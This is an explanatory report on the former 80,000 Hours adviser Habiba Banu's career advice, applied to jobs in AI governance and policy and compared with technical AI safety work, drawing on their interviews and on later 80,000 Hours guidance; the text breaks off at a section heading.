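# Habiba Banu's advice on careers in AI governance and policy

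## Who Habiba Banu is and what they have said in public

Habiba Banu runs Spiro, a tuberculosis charity. From 2020 to 2023 they were a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on using their careers to help with large global problems. They held more than 800 calls there with people deciding what to work on. Some of their advice relates to AI governance, which is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Banu used the surname Islam until about 2023, so almost everything they said about careers appeared under the name Habiba Islam. When they announced Spiro's launch in November 2023, they gave their name as Habiba Banu, "formerly Habiba Islam".

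80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. It is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others and act on them. Its advice starts with which of the world's problems a person should work on, a question most careers services don't address. Effective altruists call this comparison of problems cause prioritisation. During Banu's years there, the advisers knew most about careers that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and they counted AI among the possible causes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had narrowed its main focus to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Its current AI career guides follow from that later decision,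 so they are poor evidence of what Banu advised.

People do AI governance work in several kinds of institution. In governments, officials and legislative staff draft rules on what AI developers must test or disclose, and regulators enforce them. Think tanks write proposals and explanations that officials draw on, though they mostly have no power to make decisions themselves. AI companies employ policy staff, some to deal with governments and some to write the company's own rules on when a model is safe enough to release. University researchers in law, economics and political science study questions that take longer to answer, such as who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. The field overlaps with technical AI safety, the research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave safely. A civil servant who tests models for a regulator, for example, is arguably doing both.

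### From the bar to career advice

Banu's training is closer to governance than to engineering. They studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and qualified as a barrister, then spent four years as a management consultant at PwC, specialising in operations for public and non-profit clients. They were then senior administrator at two Oxford research centres: the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks including those from advanced AI, and the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists study how to do the most good. According to *Habiba Banu*, a short biography by the charity Giving What We Can, in 2011, while still a student, Banu signed the charity's pledge to give away 10% of their income. Banu is now a trustee of the charity's UK arm.

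None of these posts was in AI governance, and Banu had not worked as a researcher either. In the second half of an interview with 80,000 Hours, they recalled that they never considered graduate study while at university, that they took only exams and wrote no dissertation, and that trying some research then would have been useful. Their closest formal tie to the field was advising the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation for legal research on the long-term future, which they declared as a conflict of interest when they praised the project on air. They seem to have learned about policy careers mainly by talking to people who had them or wanted them.

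Banu left 80,000 Hours in the summer of 2023, partly because they had become less convinced of existential risk from AI. That November, Banu founded Spiro with Roxanne Heston, who had worked on AI policy in the US government. Spiro's field workers visit the homes of people with tuberculosis in Pakistan, screen their families and start young children on preventive medicine. By mid-2026, Banu was sole chief executive and the charity had reached more than 5,900 people with that medicine. In August it met a $512,000 fundraising goal to expand across Sindh province.

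### How an advising call worked

Anyone could apply for a free call, but the team spoke to only about half of the people who applied in 2021, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022). Michelle Hutchinson, a fellow adviser who gave the long interview with Banu, worried that the other half would take a refusal as a judgment of how promising they were. She said the team was only judging whom it could help most, and the decision sometimes depended on whether an adviser happened to know someone with a similar project.

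Before the call, applicants who got through filled in a form with questions about what they meant by "positive impact" and how they would rank the world's problems. Banu used these questions to introduce cause prioritisation. Since few people expect a careers adviser to ask about their ethics, Banu first asked permission to spend part of the call on it. Banu told 80,000 Hours in an interview that they scheduled 30 minutes but kept the full hour free in case the call ran over. Hutchinson said the first two thirds of a call were usually spent learning about the person, and the rest discussing how they might test a direction, whom they should meet and what they should apply for.

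Much of the value came after the call. Banu introduced people to experts and hiring managers, pointed them to specific vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board (which then listed 800 or 900), and sometimes sent them LinkedIn profiles of people further along a path to show what it looked like. Banu would check in by email a few months later. Luca, one of the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea, had a call with Banu in July 2020, when he was weighing options from academic research to running for office. He told Banu on air that the introductions had given him a conversation almost every week for a month with someone who did one of the jobs he was considering.

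Banu also helped organisations in the effective altruism and existential risk world fill posts. When an organisation asked for help, Banu would search the team's contacts, draw up a shortlist and encourage the most likely candidates to apply. They called these searches "mini hunts", and one filled an operations post at a policy organisation.

The team was small when Banu arrived. Niel Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson described a group of four, formed by merging the advising and headhunting teams. It then grew quickly. In *80,000 Hours wants to talk to more people than ever*, Banu (2021) counted more than 750 calls by the middle of December 2021, already a record for the organisation. The final figure for the year, which Banu gave a few weeks later, was over 830, with a target of more than 1,200 for 2022. In an interview published in March 2022, Banu said they had held about 390 calls "this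 year". This must mean 2021, because Hutchinson still refers there to Matt Reardon, an adviser who started that year, as a future colleague. Banu therefore held nearly half of the team's calls. Some of their weeks were full of calls and others had none. Banu's total of more than 800 calls comes from the note announcing their departure (Banu, 2023), by which time they had held no calls for several months.

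It is harder to tell whether the calls did any good, as Banu openly acknowledged. About 70% of callers rated the conversation six or seven out of seven for usefulness. A wider survey of users drew replies from 175 of the more than 800 people the organisation had advised by then. About half said the advising had been important in their taking a job or changing career, and 26% called it the most important of the organisation's services for that change. Banu warned that people whose lives had changed were the most likely to reply, and noted that 37% had not mentioned their call at all. When callers said there was a 90% chance they would be doing something else without the advising, the team typically estimated its influence at closer to 30%. The team's preferred measure converts other people's work into years of an adviser's own effort. By that measure, one year of advising produced four or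 five years' worth of valuable work, though Banu said this could be wrong by a factor of ten. None of these figures covers AI governance separately, so they can't be used to estimate how well Banu's advice served people who went into policy.

Banu also said "there's only so many areas that I actually know that much about," which limited what they could offer. The team had some specialist knowledge of careers that reduce existential risk, and Banu knew much less about other careers. AI governance was probably among the areas Banu knew better, since it is a career that reduces existential risk, but Banu did not list the fields they felt sure of.

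### The public record

Nearly everything of substance that Banu has said in public comes from two long conversations, neither of which is about AI governance. Banu is the only guest on Hear This Idea's *Habiba Islam on Planning a High-Impact Career and Ambitious Altruism*, an episode of almost an hour and a half from early 2022, so it is the fullest statement of how they thought a person should plan a career. Governance comes up in examples. Banu mentions a doctoral student of AI regulation whom they had advised and suggests the economics of AI as a specialism worth building. They also name 10 Downing Street and the White House as places an ambitious person might aim for, but do not explain how to get there.

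The second conversation, with Hutchinson, dates from March 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. Rob Wiblin, then the organisation's head of research, asked the questions, and 80,000 Hours released the conversation in two parts. The first part, on its main podcast, runs about 95 minutes and contains most of the material relevant to this report. In it, Banu discusses choosing problems, leaving the corporate sector for policy or operations, and several people who had changed course. The second part, on the sister podcast 80k After Hours, lasts a little over an hour. It covers advice for students and the evidence on advising, but does not specifically discuss governance careers.

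Some advice that could be mistaken for Banu's came from other people. Banu and Hutchinson both gave advice in the interview, and its clearest recommendation of government jobs is Hutchinson's. Banu did say that much of the advice Hutchinson had given on the same podcast in 2020 still held, but that general endorsement does not show that Banu agrees with every point. In a recording on 80k After Hours, Banu reads aloud an article on ambition that Benjamin Todd, a colleague at 80,000 Hours, wrote. Banu also recommended the article.

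Banu's other public statements are minor. An undated event notice by Harrison advertises a talk in which Banu would explain the advice to "explore, be picky, and be ambitious" and describe people now in journalism, government and research. This is the closest thing to a public talk on government careers, but no recording seems to exist. The posts listed under the name Habiba on a mirror of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, are the December 2021 invitation to apply for advising, a March 2022 notice of the interview, and a personal response in January 2023 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email. In the comments on their own forum profile, Banu mostly discusses how a community should argue and how much anger it should tolerate when an organisation has done something wrong. The 2023 departure note discusses AI as a reason for leaving but contains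 no advice for people entering the field.

Banu gave a lot of advice but is not publicly known to have discussed careers in AI governance at length. This fits how they described the advisers' work. In the After Hours conversation, Wiblin brought up an essay by the philosopher Agnes Callard, who argues that advice to strangers tends to become platitudes, and Banu replied that the advisers seldom prescribed specific steps. Banu's one exception was a general technique, a series of small tests that starts with reading about a field and takes a little more time at each stage. The advisers shared particulars, such as a name or a vacancy, with individuals in private calls.

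Readers can still infer a fair amount from Banu's general advice. Banu meant their method of choosing and testing a path for any large problem, so it applies fairly directly to AI governance, and their remarks about lawyers, consultants and policy jobs show which moves they thought sensible. Wiblin had asked for examples of people who changed career after advising, as Hutchinson reminded him, so these people's stories show that a route exists but are little guide to the odds of completing it. Banu's remarks give no basis for inferring which degree they would recommend for a policy job, or whether they would recommend starting in a ministry or a think tank. Both interviews also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the government institutes for testing advanced AI that followed a year later, so Banu could not have considered those institutes as employers.

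## How Banu advised people to choose a career path and prepare for it

Banu advised people to decide which of the world's problems matters most, list the careers that could help with it, pick out those likely to suit them, and test these before committing. Most people instead start with the skills they used last and look for the next job those skills could get them. Banu told 80,000 Hours that people who do this overlook paths that are open to them. Many of the people Banu knew in high-impact careers had degrees with no direct link to their work.

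### Choosing the problem before the job

Before comparing problems, a person needs some idea of what they mean by doing good. Banu suggested writing a few sentences of best guesses, then listing the points they are least sure of. Banu had studied moral philosophy and still found the exercise clarifying. It can reveal different values among people who share a label. One environmentalist may value nature for its own sake, while another mainly wants to spare people from droughts and floods. The second might decide on reflection that some other problem threatens more people.

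The rest of the question is factual, and Banu told Hear This Idea that nobody can settle it just by thinking. Banu advised starting from an existing list, such as the problem profiles on the 80,000 Hours website or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A person can then sort the list roughly by how many people or animals each problem affects, how bad things could get, and how few people already work on it. On calls, Banu illustrated how uneven attention can be by saying that climate change gets about a tenth of what the US spends on welfare, and pandemic prevention about a tenth of that.

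The person then asks what is holding up progress on the chosen problem, and which careers could help. Banu pointed out that some kinds of work are useful for almost any problem, including research, advocacy, policy and running organisations. Another is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. This should produce a long list, including jobs the person would never have thought of based on their degree.

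Banu also chose this order as a counterweight to most careers advice, which already tells people to find work they love. That reason doesn't show that the problem matters more than how well the job suits the person. Banu also accepted that efforts on a single problem vary a great deal in value, so someone can choose the right problem and still end up in a fairly useless job. A mistake at the start also affects every later step, so the advice depends heavily on whether AI belongs at the top of the list. Banu's answer to that question later changed.

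### Testing the options

Personal fit is how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work compared with other work open to them. Banu called it one of the most decisive factors in choosing from the long list, because a career lasts for decades and people do their best work when they look forward to it on most days.

Fit is hard to predict, though. Students have usually seen little outside education, and even an internship can give them the wrong impression. Banu warned that a bad few months may be due more to the particular job or the rest of the person's life than to the kind of work. To make a first guess, people can look back over the past month for tasks that gave them energy, and ask those who know them well what they are good at.

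After that, Banu advised people to work through what she called a "ladder of cheap tests" in the After Hours conversation with 80,000 Hours. They read about a field, talk to people in it, try something that takes a couple of weeks, then something that takes a few months, such as an internship, and finally take a job. Each step takes more time, and they learn more from it, so they can drop a poor option after a weekend instead of a year. The early steps mostly test interest. Only the later ones would show that someone who enjoys reading about AI regulation is bad at negotiating it.

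After graduating, Neel, one of Banu's callers, interned at Google DeepMind, two academic centres working on AI safety and a trading firm, then took a job at the AI company Anthropic. To choose between options, he wrote out his considerations, ranked them and asked people he trusted for comments. Banu recommended this method to others. Neel was heading for technical work, but the method is not specific to it.

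In Banu's view, a useful career plan sets out the person's main uncertainties, how they will reduce them, and a few practical next steps, rather than a schedule for the next forty years. It also has a Plan B, and a Plan Z to fall back on if everything else fails.

### Exploring, building skills and using them

Banu described three priorities that compete for a person's time: exploring (trying different kinds of work), investing (building skills to become very good at something) and deploying (using those skills to do good directly). Everyone does some of each at every stage of a career, but the mix usually shifts with age from exploring towards investing and later towards deploying. Banu thought it well worth spending a few years exploring before settling on a field to become expert in.

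Some junior jobs, for instance at a very effective charity or an AI safety company, were an exception because they let a person do a lot of good and learn at the same time. Banu told people to watch for such openings but not to feel they had failed if they didn't find one early.

Investing builds career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, connections and savings that make later work more effective. Some of it, such as the ability to run a project, is useful almost anywhere. Banu acquired this general kind at PwC, and told Hear This Idea that "possibly people can do better than I did". Banu recommended aiming for something narrower, such as the economics of AI.

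Banu's experience suggests that building general career capital closes off some options, even though it appeals to people because it seems to keep their options open. Four years of consulting had trained Banu to like fast-paced work, and by 2022 they thought it unlikely that they would ever go into research. By contrast, someone who specializes by spending five years on the economics of AI has less to fall back on if they lose interest in AI, though their knowledge of economics would still be useful elsewhere.

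Banu urged people to apply for a grant before letting the cost of training stop them. Banu gave the example of Sophie, whom Hutchinson had advised. Sophie had always meant to become a surgeon, but used early-career funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, to switch to preventing pandemics.

### The case for specialising early

People who are unsure what to do tend to put off choosing. Banu sympathised, but thought people overlook the downside of delay. "We can't all be kicking the can down the road," Banu said. If the world needs professors of biosecurity policy who are deeply knowledgeable, respected and well connected, some people have to start on that path when they are young.

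Banu advised people worried about picking the wrong specialism to think of themselves as part of a group. If many people who want to do good each specialise in something different, some will turn out to have chosen badly, but the group will have the experts it needs. For example, Banu thought it better for one of two people to do direct work, meaning a job that itself acts on the problem, and the other to earn money to donate, than for each to do a bit of both.

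Luca raised two objections on Hear This Idea. The first was that in ten years a person's views or the world may have changed, and the specialism may no longer be worth having. The second was that years spent in a place like a consulting firm might change what a person cares about. Banu replied to the first that people should investigate as much as they can at university or in their first few working years, and look for whatever would be most likely to change their minds. Banu added that a choice can be reasonable when someone makes it even if it turns out wrong. Banu didn't answer the second objection.

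The reply is only partly convincing. Spreading bets does little for the person whose bet fails, and it protects the group only if its members can be wrong about different things. A hundred people who specialise in different areas of AI policy have all bet that AI policy matters. Luca himself gave a better defence when he said that people change direction in their late twenties and thirties far more often than he had expected at 18. Banu agreed that this takes the pressure off any single decision. It also weakens the case for hurrying, since some people who switch late evidently do well.

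### The case for ambition

Banu thought that people who want to do good should aim higher than they would for themselves. The personal benefits of success level off. Fin, the other host of Hear This Idea, said that having $10 billion is nowhere near 10,000 times better than having $1 million. But for someone who plans to give the money away, it is roughly 10,000 times better, because it can help roughly 10,000 times as many people. A risk that would be foolish to take for personal gain can therefore make sense when the benefits go to others.

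The usual tool for comparing such gambles is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good it would be. Suppose a safe job has a 90% chance of doing one unit of good, and a long shot has a 2% chance of doing 100. The long shot has the higher expected value, 2 compared with 0.9, although it will almost certainly fail. In cases like this, the best outcome accounts for nearly all the value. Banu therefore suggested asking what success would look like on each path and giving the answer a lot of weight when ranking the paths. For people drawn to politics or policy, Banu mentioned becoming an elected official or working in Number 10 or the White House.

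Banu argued this most fully in a third long interview, Clearer Thinking's *Ambition and expected value at extremes* (2022). They also advised anyone trying something unlikely to succeed to prepare for failure by building skills that other employers would recognise and having other plans ready. With that preparation, Banu thought underconfidence was a worse mistake than overconfidence, because an underconfident person never tries. They admitted that they had wanted to be prime minister as a child but had since grown complacent.

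The host, Spencer Greenberg, asked whether this meant that someone with a one-in-a-million chance of building a time machine should spend their life trying. Banu first said they might want a million people to try, but then backed away, conceding that expected value gives strange answers when probabilities are tiny and stakes are huge. They suggested not using it below some very small probability, though they weren't sure how to justify the cut-off. Greenberg's rule was to aim for things with a 10% to 50% chance of success. Banu found that reasonable but said it depends on what counts as success, since an academic might have a fair chance of a permanent post and a much smaller one of changing the field.

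To illustrate the group argument, Greenberg also said that if a thousand people each take a one-in-a-thousand chance, at least one of them is quite likely to succeed. The probability is about 63% if the chances are independent. This argument applies better to research than to politics. When a thousand people want the same job in Number 10, one of them will get it anyway, so the world gains only the difference between that person and the next best candidate. People also misjudge their odds. The Benjamin Todd article that Banu read aloud, 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious*, now opens with a warning that more than 75% of players in the top division of US college basketball expected to turn professional, but only 2% did.

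Banu's one firm limit was that people should rule out projects that could make the world much worse if they went wrong. Banu set this limit when Fin asked how listeners might misunderstand the message. A good long shot leaves things about as they were if it fails. Banu granted that such projects are hard to find where the stakes are very high, and jobs in government can also carry the risk of making things much worse.

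### Bankman-Fried and the correction

Banu cited what effective altruists had achieved in ten years as evidence that ambition gets results. Open Philanthropy had committed billions of dollars, and Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, had quoted the philosopher Toby Ord at the UN. She also cited Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made billions in cryptocurrency in order to give them away. Hutchinson also praised Bankman-Fried in the March 2022 interview, saying that he had once considered politics and that his choice to earn money instead now looked excellent.

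Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and customers could not get their money back. 80,000 Hours admitted in *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) that it had held him up as a model, and it began removing the praise from its website. Prosecutors charged him in December, and a jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Banu wrote a Twitter thread about the harm FTX had done.

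In May 2023, 80,000 Hours listed changes to its advice. It now cited Bankman-Fried as a warning in its guidance on earning to give, and was more sceptical of trying to get extremely rich for charity, without ruling it out. It advised readers to generally limit possible harm to themselves and the world before looking for large gains. It also put more weight on good character, toned down its language about doing "the most good", and began to check its success stories more carefully. It still believed many people underrate ambition. Todd made the changes with two other colleagues, so they are not a statement of Banu's views, although the rest of the team had some input.

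Banu stated the limit on harmful projects nine months before FTX fell, in the same conversation in which they cited Bankman-Fried as a success. The rule was sound, but it is of little use unless people look for harm, and success makes them less likely to look. Bankman-Fried's fall also weakens Banu's evidence that big bets pay off. They had inferred this from a few spectacular winners, one of whom turned out to be a fraud, without counting the people whose bets had failed.

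### An invented example

Consider an invented example, Nora, a 22-year-old politics graduate interested in AI policy. Her last job was in a member of parliament's office, and the obvious next step is a similar job with another member. Following Banu's steps in order, she first writes down what she cares about, compares AI with pandemics and climate change, and puts AI narrowly ahead. She also notes what would change her mind. Then she asks who could improve the rules on AI and lists civil servants, parliamentary researchers, think-tank analysts, policy staff at AI companies and journalists. Looking back over the past month, she finds that drafting briefings energised her and canvassing wore her out, so she moves the jobs that involve the most writing to the top of her list.

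She spends a weekend reading a proposed AI law and the arguments about it. Over the next month she talks to four people who do the jobs on her list. She takes two weeks to write a short paper on who should pay when an AI system causes harm, and asks two of the four to criticise it. The paper helps her get a three-month internship at a think tank, where she enjoys the analysis but is frustrated that nobody has to act on it. She applies to the civil service.

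Nora turned down a place at a consulting firm and studies the economics of AI in the evenings. Her best outcome is to be advising a prime minister on AI at 40. If that fails, her economics will still get her ordinary policy work. Before accepting a more powerful post, she asks what damage she could do in it. Nora, not Banu, chose the employers here.

### If AI leaves less time

Nora's plan takes about 18 years to reach its best outcome. There seemed to be enough time for that when Banu was advising. They used to surprise callers with a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a huge scale. A 22-year-old graduate would have been about 50 by then.

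Todd gave much shorter timelines in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026). He cited Jack Clark of Anthropic's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research by the end of 2028. That is an earlier milestone than the one Cotra forecast, but Todd thought it could set off very rapid change. He described three scenarios, ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest.

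For people who want to act soon, Todd recommended a move that takes months. They would read 11 core texts, take a short course, and decide whether operations, communications and policy, or technical research suits them. They would also ask people at organisations they like what would make them a strong candidate within three months, apply widely, and produce a piece of work to show employers. These are the lower steps of Banu's ladder, taken faster and with earlier job applications. Todd said people can get into policy and government roles this way in a couple of months, but gave no figures on how many of those who try succeed.

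In the earliest scenario, much of Banu's advice on building expertise comes too late. Someone who began a doctorate in the economics of AI in 2026 would probably finish after 2029, and a young specialist in biosecurity policy would not be a professor by then. If progress stalls for decades, someone who specialized early does well, and someone who rushed into the first available job may regret having learned so little.

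Todd answered that timing should depend on how much influence a person has now. A senior official can shape rules this year and loses a great deal by waiting. A new graduate has little influence to lose, so they can reasonably prepare for the slower scenarios even if they think the fast one is quite likely. Banu's idea of a group that spreads its bets works better for timing than for choosing a specialism within AI, because people who plan for different dates really are betting on different things. For someone like Nora, the safest choice may be the kind of junior job that Banu told people to watch for, which would let her do some good before 2029 and teach her something she could still use in 2045.

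## Routes into governance, useful backgrounds and the comparison with technical work

Banu came closest to listing the ways into AI governance in two stories about people they had helped: a law student working on AI regulation, and a woman who took an operations job at a policy organisation. Banu said less about government. 80,000 Hours has since published detailed guidance on governance jobs, which supports some of Banu's advice and complicates the rest.

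### Legal research and company policy teams

Jonas was writing a doctorate on AI regulation when he spoke to Banu and Hutchinson. The call was one of Banu's first, during a work trial before 80,000 Hours hired them. Jonas already knew some of Nick Bostrom's ideas about AI and existential risk. The advisers introduced him to people setting up the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research organisation that Banu also advised. Banu told Hear This Idea that he became fundamental to getting it started. By early 2022 the project had a research agenda and a fellowship scheme. Jonas was helping to run the project and had taken a policy internship at Google DeepMind.

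Banu admired Jonas for filling a gap, since legal scholars seldom choose their questions by how much the answers would matter for the long-term future. Banu hoped academics in other disciplines would start more projects like Jonas's and the Global Priorities Institute. When Wiblin asked whether too many people wanted to found something of their own, Banu thought effective altruists were, if anything, too hesitant. Hutchinson told 80,000 Hours that some people were overconfident about founding projects and that she would rather see people join forces. The interview made clear that Banu had ties to both of the organisations they praised.

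The story is less useful to someone with no background in the field, because Jonas had specialised in AI regulation before he applied for advice. Banu didn't say whether he needed the doctorate, how he got the internship or what he did at DeepMind. In a 2023 review of governance careers, 80,000 Hours said a company's policy staff can work out how a model might cause harm, propose internal rules on security and outside testing, and help the company comply with the law. Banu didn't discuss the review's warning that companies have strong commercial reasons to build more powerful systems, and that people with close ties to them may find it hard to conclude that development should slow down.

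80,000 Hours' review was also less favourable than Banu to academic research. Several experts had told 80,000 Hours that much research on AI governance might prove useless, so it hesitated to recommend an ordinary academic career to beginners unless they had found a particular programme and mentors who would help them with important questions. It suggested that people test themselves by writing responses to existing policy work, but spend no more than about a month on this unless they received funding or very encouraging feedback. Jonas probably avoided some of these problems by joining colleagues who had a research agenda.

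### Policy organisations and think tanks

In the second story, a policy organisation advertised a job in operations strategy, and Banu sent the hiring manager the names of a few people who might suit it. One of them had already seen the advert but hadn't applied because she thought she wasn't qualified. The manager wrote to her that 80,000 Hours thought she would be an excellent fit. She applied, proved to be the best candidate and got the job.

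Banu didn't name the organisation or say whether it worked on AI, and the job was to help run it rather than to write policy. Still, it is a way into governance for people with no policy training. Banu also recommended junior operations jobs to new graduates, including being a personal assistant to someone doing important work. Banu thought the gap before a master's degree was a good time for this, since employers tend to forgive an unusual choice at that stage. They gave no advice on becoming a policy analyst.

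80,000 Hours' current guide, *AI policy in the US government*, recommends junior think-tank jobs to people who later want to work in Congress or the executive branch, because they can learn a subject, publish and get to know people in Washington. Many government staff also spend time at contractors such as RAND, a large research organisation, either early in their careers or while their party is out of power. Many think tanks hire foreigners, but most of the federal government does not, so people without US citizenship may end up staying at a think tank.

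### Government

Banu mentioned high office only as an example of ambition. They cited Number 10 and the White House, and told Clearer Thinking that becoming president was the kind of long shot that could be worth attempting. They did not discuss ordinary government jobs. When Wiblin asked both advisers which new jobs or paths had caught their attention, Banu talked about patient philanthropy, which means investing money now to give away later.

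Hutchinson answered that she was excited about people working in government and at the UN. She thought people who want to do good are drawn to organisations with a specific mission, because it is easier to follow a mission someone else has set than to find a useful role in a huge bureaucracy like the UK civil service. But governments do much of the world's work, she said, so people who want to protect the future need to be there. Banu did not dispute this or add to it.

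80,000 Hours now makes a more detailed case for working in the US government. It argues that putting a policy into practice is often harder than thinking of one. Its example is the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because of illegally made fentanyl. AI could likewise change faster than the rules on it. Even fairly junior staff can have influence, since politicians have little time to master a subject and rely on people they trust.

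However, 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion to a senior post takes so long. In 2023, it described starting low and working up as the standard government track. It now rates political appointments and jobs in Congress more highly. People in Congress often start on one member's staff and move to a committee. It also suggests state governments, which act faster and attract fewer applicants, though federal law could override what they do. White House jobs mostly go to people with long-standing government contacts or senior experience, so Banu's example makes more sense as a long-term goal than as the next job to apply for.

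Several barriers could rule a person out. Most federal jobs require US citizenship and living in or near Washington, or at least travelling there often. Many are partisan, and a past donation to one party can exclude someone from jobs with the other. Some require a security clearance, which can take many months, and current use of illegal drugs, including marijuana even in states that have legalised it, will generally disqualify an applicant. The hours are often long, and an election can end the job. Checking all this takes an afternoon, so it belongs at the start of Banu's sequence of low-effort tests, well before a master's degree in public policy.

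There is also a greater risk of doing harm than in most other governance work. A well-meaning official could make AI safety look like one party's cause, falsely reassure people that the risks are under control, or block a technology that would have helped people. Governments are slow to reverse mistakes. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid, where possible, actions that might have a large negative effect. Banu set nearly the same limit on ambitious projects, but it is hard to follow in a job where people may never learn whether a policy they worked on did any good.

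### Law, consulting and unrelated degrees

As a former consultant, Banu enjoyed advising people in corporate jobs. Banu thought these people often didn't see how useful their skills would be in policy or operations, especially if they knew few effective altruists. Banu remembered having no time or energy while consulting to think about larger questions, let alone apply for jobs, and suggested taking some leave for this or agreeing on goals with friends.

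Banu didn't say which consulting skills carry over to policy, but two British job adverts give some idea. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advertised a £44,620 strategy job at the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI. It said it would assess candidates on communicating, making decisions and "delivering at pace", and warned that whoever got the job would often be working in areas they were still learning about, as consultants do. For a £40,415 job on transformative AI, the department called experience in government, policy or AI desirable but not essential, and set a written exercise. Both jobs look much more open to generalists than most of the American ones.

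Banu also did not worry much about what people had studied, and told 80,000 Hours that some qualified doctors had gone on to AI safety research. Banu advised school pupils to choose a subject they would enjoy and be good at, because good grades stay useful.

This holds up better for first degrees than for later ones. Employers in Washington value master's degrees in policy, law degrees and relevant doctorates, and often require or strongly prefer one for senior posts. 80,000 Hours also says a job that shows real knowledge of AI is often worth more than a general policy background. A history graduate can still enter the field, but may need another qualification or some work on AI first. Of the backgrounds Banu discussed, law has the clearest support, from both Jonas's story and the current guidance, though Banu never said lawyers had an advantage.

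### The value of an introduction

Jonas and the operations hire both seem to have been capable of the work before Banu helped them, but he needed to meet the right people and she needed a reason to apply. Banu noticed that some callers had likewise seen a vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board but applied only after an adviser told them they might be a good fit. Hutchinson said people find it hard to judge their own chances when hundreds apply, as 600 did for a job her sister got. She added that applying can help even those who narrowly miss out, because employers recommend strong candidates to each other. Contacts also matter in Washington, where 80,000 Hours says it is not unusual for someone trying to enter a new area to have 20 to 30 informal conversations.

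These are selected success stories, and Hutchinson described the failures only in general terms. Some people changed career, found three years later that the new work didn't suit them and went back, while others burned out.

It is also unclear how much difference the advice made, even in the successful cases. Banu said that advising relatively rarely sent someone in a completely new direction, because most callers would have come across the same ideas eventually. They thought it might more often bring a person into a useful job four or five years sooner. This seems more likely in Jonas's case, since he was already studying AI regulation and might well have met the project's founders on his own.

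Some decisions need little evidence, though. One adviser's encouragement is reason enough to spend a few hours on an application, but a poor reason to start a three-year doctorate.

### Research engineering

When Wiblin asked about important gaps in effective altruism, Banu pointed to a technical role. Several new AI safety projects had started that year and needed good research engineers, who write the code and run the experiments on a machine-learning team. Banu told 80,000 Hours that people hadn't yet realised how much good this job could do.

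Software engineers who wanted to help often assumed they had to get a PhD and become researchers. Banu pointed out that research is quite a different skill from software engineering, and that research engineering was well worth considering instead. This advice is compatible with Banu's warning against planning a career around one's latest skills, because that warning was about choosing a problem. Once an engineer has settled on AI, it makes sense to ask how their existing skills could help.

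Banu did not say how much machine learning a software engineer would have to learn first, or how hard these jobs were to get. The only example is Neel, who did several internships, including one in research engineering.

### Hiring since 2022

The biggest change since Banu's interviews is that governments now compete for both technical and policy staff. The UK launched what became the AI Security Institute in 2023. On its *Careers* page, the institute invites researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operators from many backgrounds to apply. The choice of roles is still fairly narrow. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours' *UK Government* job page listed only 10 open roles, even though it covers animal welfare and international development as well as new technologies.

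In 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in AI advocacy outside government. By mid-2026, employers were advertising a range of policy jobs. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a London job leading an international programme on AI governance, paying about $71,000. It also listed a Washington job leading Palisade Research's policy work on Congress, and a training programme in Brussels for AI policy leaders. Its technical listings included a senior research engineer job at FAR.AI, which could be done remotely.

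These adverts show that employers want both kinds of people, but they don't show which demand has grown faster since 2022 or how many applicants each job attracts. If AI can automate AI research by the end of 2028, as in the estimate Todd cited, teams may need fewer engineers to write code for experiments.

### Choosing between governance and technical work

Banu never said whether governance or technical work does more good. They mentioned a shortage of engineers without comparing it to the need for policy staff, and they praised Jonas and Neel equally warmly. A person could still use Banu's general method to decide, but what follows is an inference from it, not advice Banu gave.

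Technical and governance work address the same problem, so the choice between them should depend first on what is holding up progress. People have a reason to prefer technical work if they think nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI safe, and governance if they think companies will skip safety measures unless the law requires them. Many people will find both views plausible, and for them personal fit should count for more.

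A software engineer who also follows politics could spend one weekend reproducing a small result from a safety paper and another writing a response to a proposed AI rule, then ask someone in each field to criticise her work. If both go well, she could give each a couple of weeks. The technical test will probably give her a clearer answer, because code either runs or fails, while she will depend more on experienced readers to judge the policy response. She should also consider whether she could stand the networking and years of not knowing whether her work had helped.

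Her circumstances may decide the question sooner. If she isn't American, most US federal jobs are closed to her, though she may still be able to work for her own government or many think tanks. If she is American and still undecided, she has some reason to start with technical work. 80,000 Hours counts jobs at AI companies and technical degrees as good preparation for policy, so they would help her if she switched later. Switching from policy to technical work would probably be harder, since her programming skills would fade. The same reasoning favours governance for a lawyer like Jonas, because he would need years of training before he could be much use as an engineer.

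She might also find a job that combines the two. In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before their release. 80,000 Hours expected this kind of auditing to need people with the technical skill to run the tests, and others who could manage relations between companies and governments. It thought someone with experience in both kinds of work could contribute a lot.

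## Why Banu thought AI risk worth a career, and why they came to doubt it

The choice between governance and technical work matters only to someone who already ranks AI among the most important problems. In 2022, Banu thought there were good reasons to rank it that highly. They told callers about Cotra's 2050 forecast, which now looks late. The date alone doesn't show why anyone should spend a career on preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, a question Banu discussed at length in both 2022 interviews.

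### Reasons that don't depend on counting future lives

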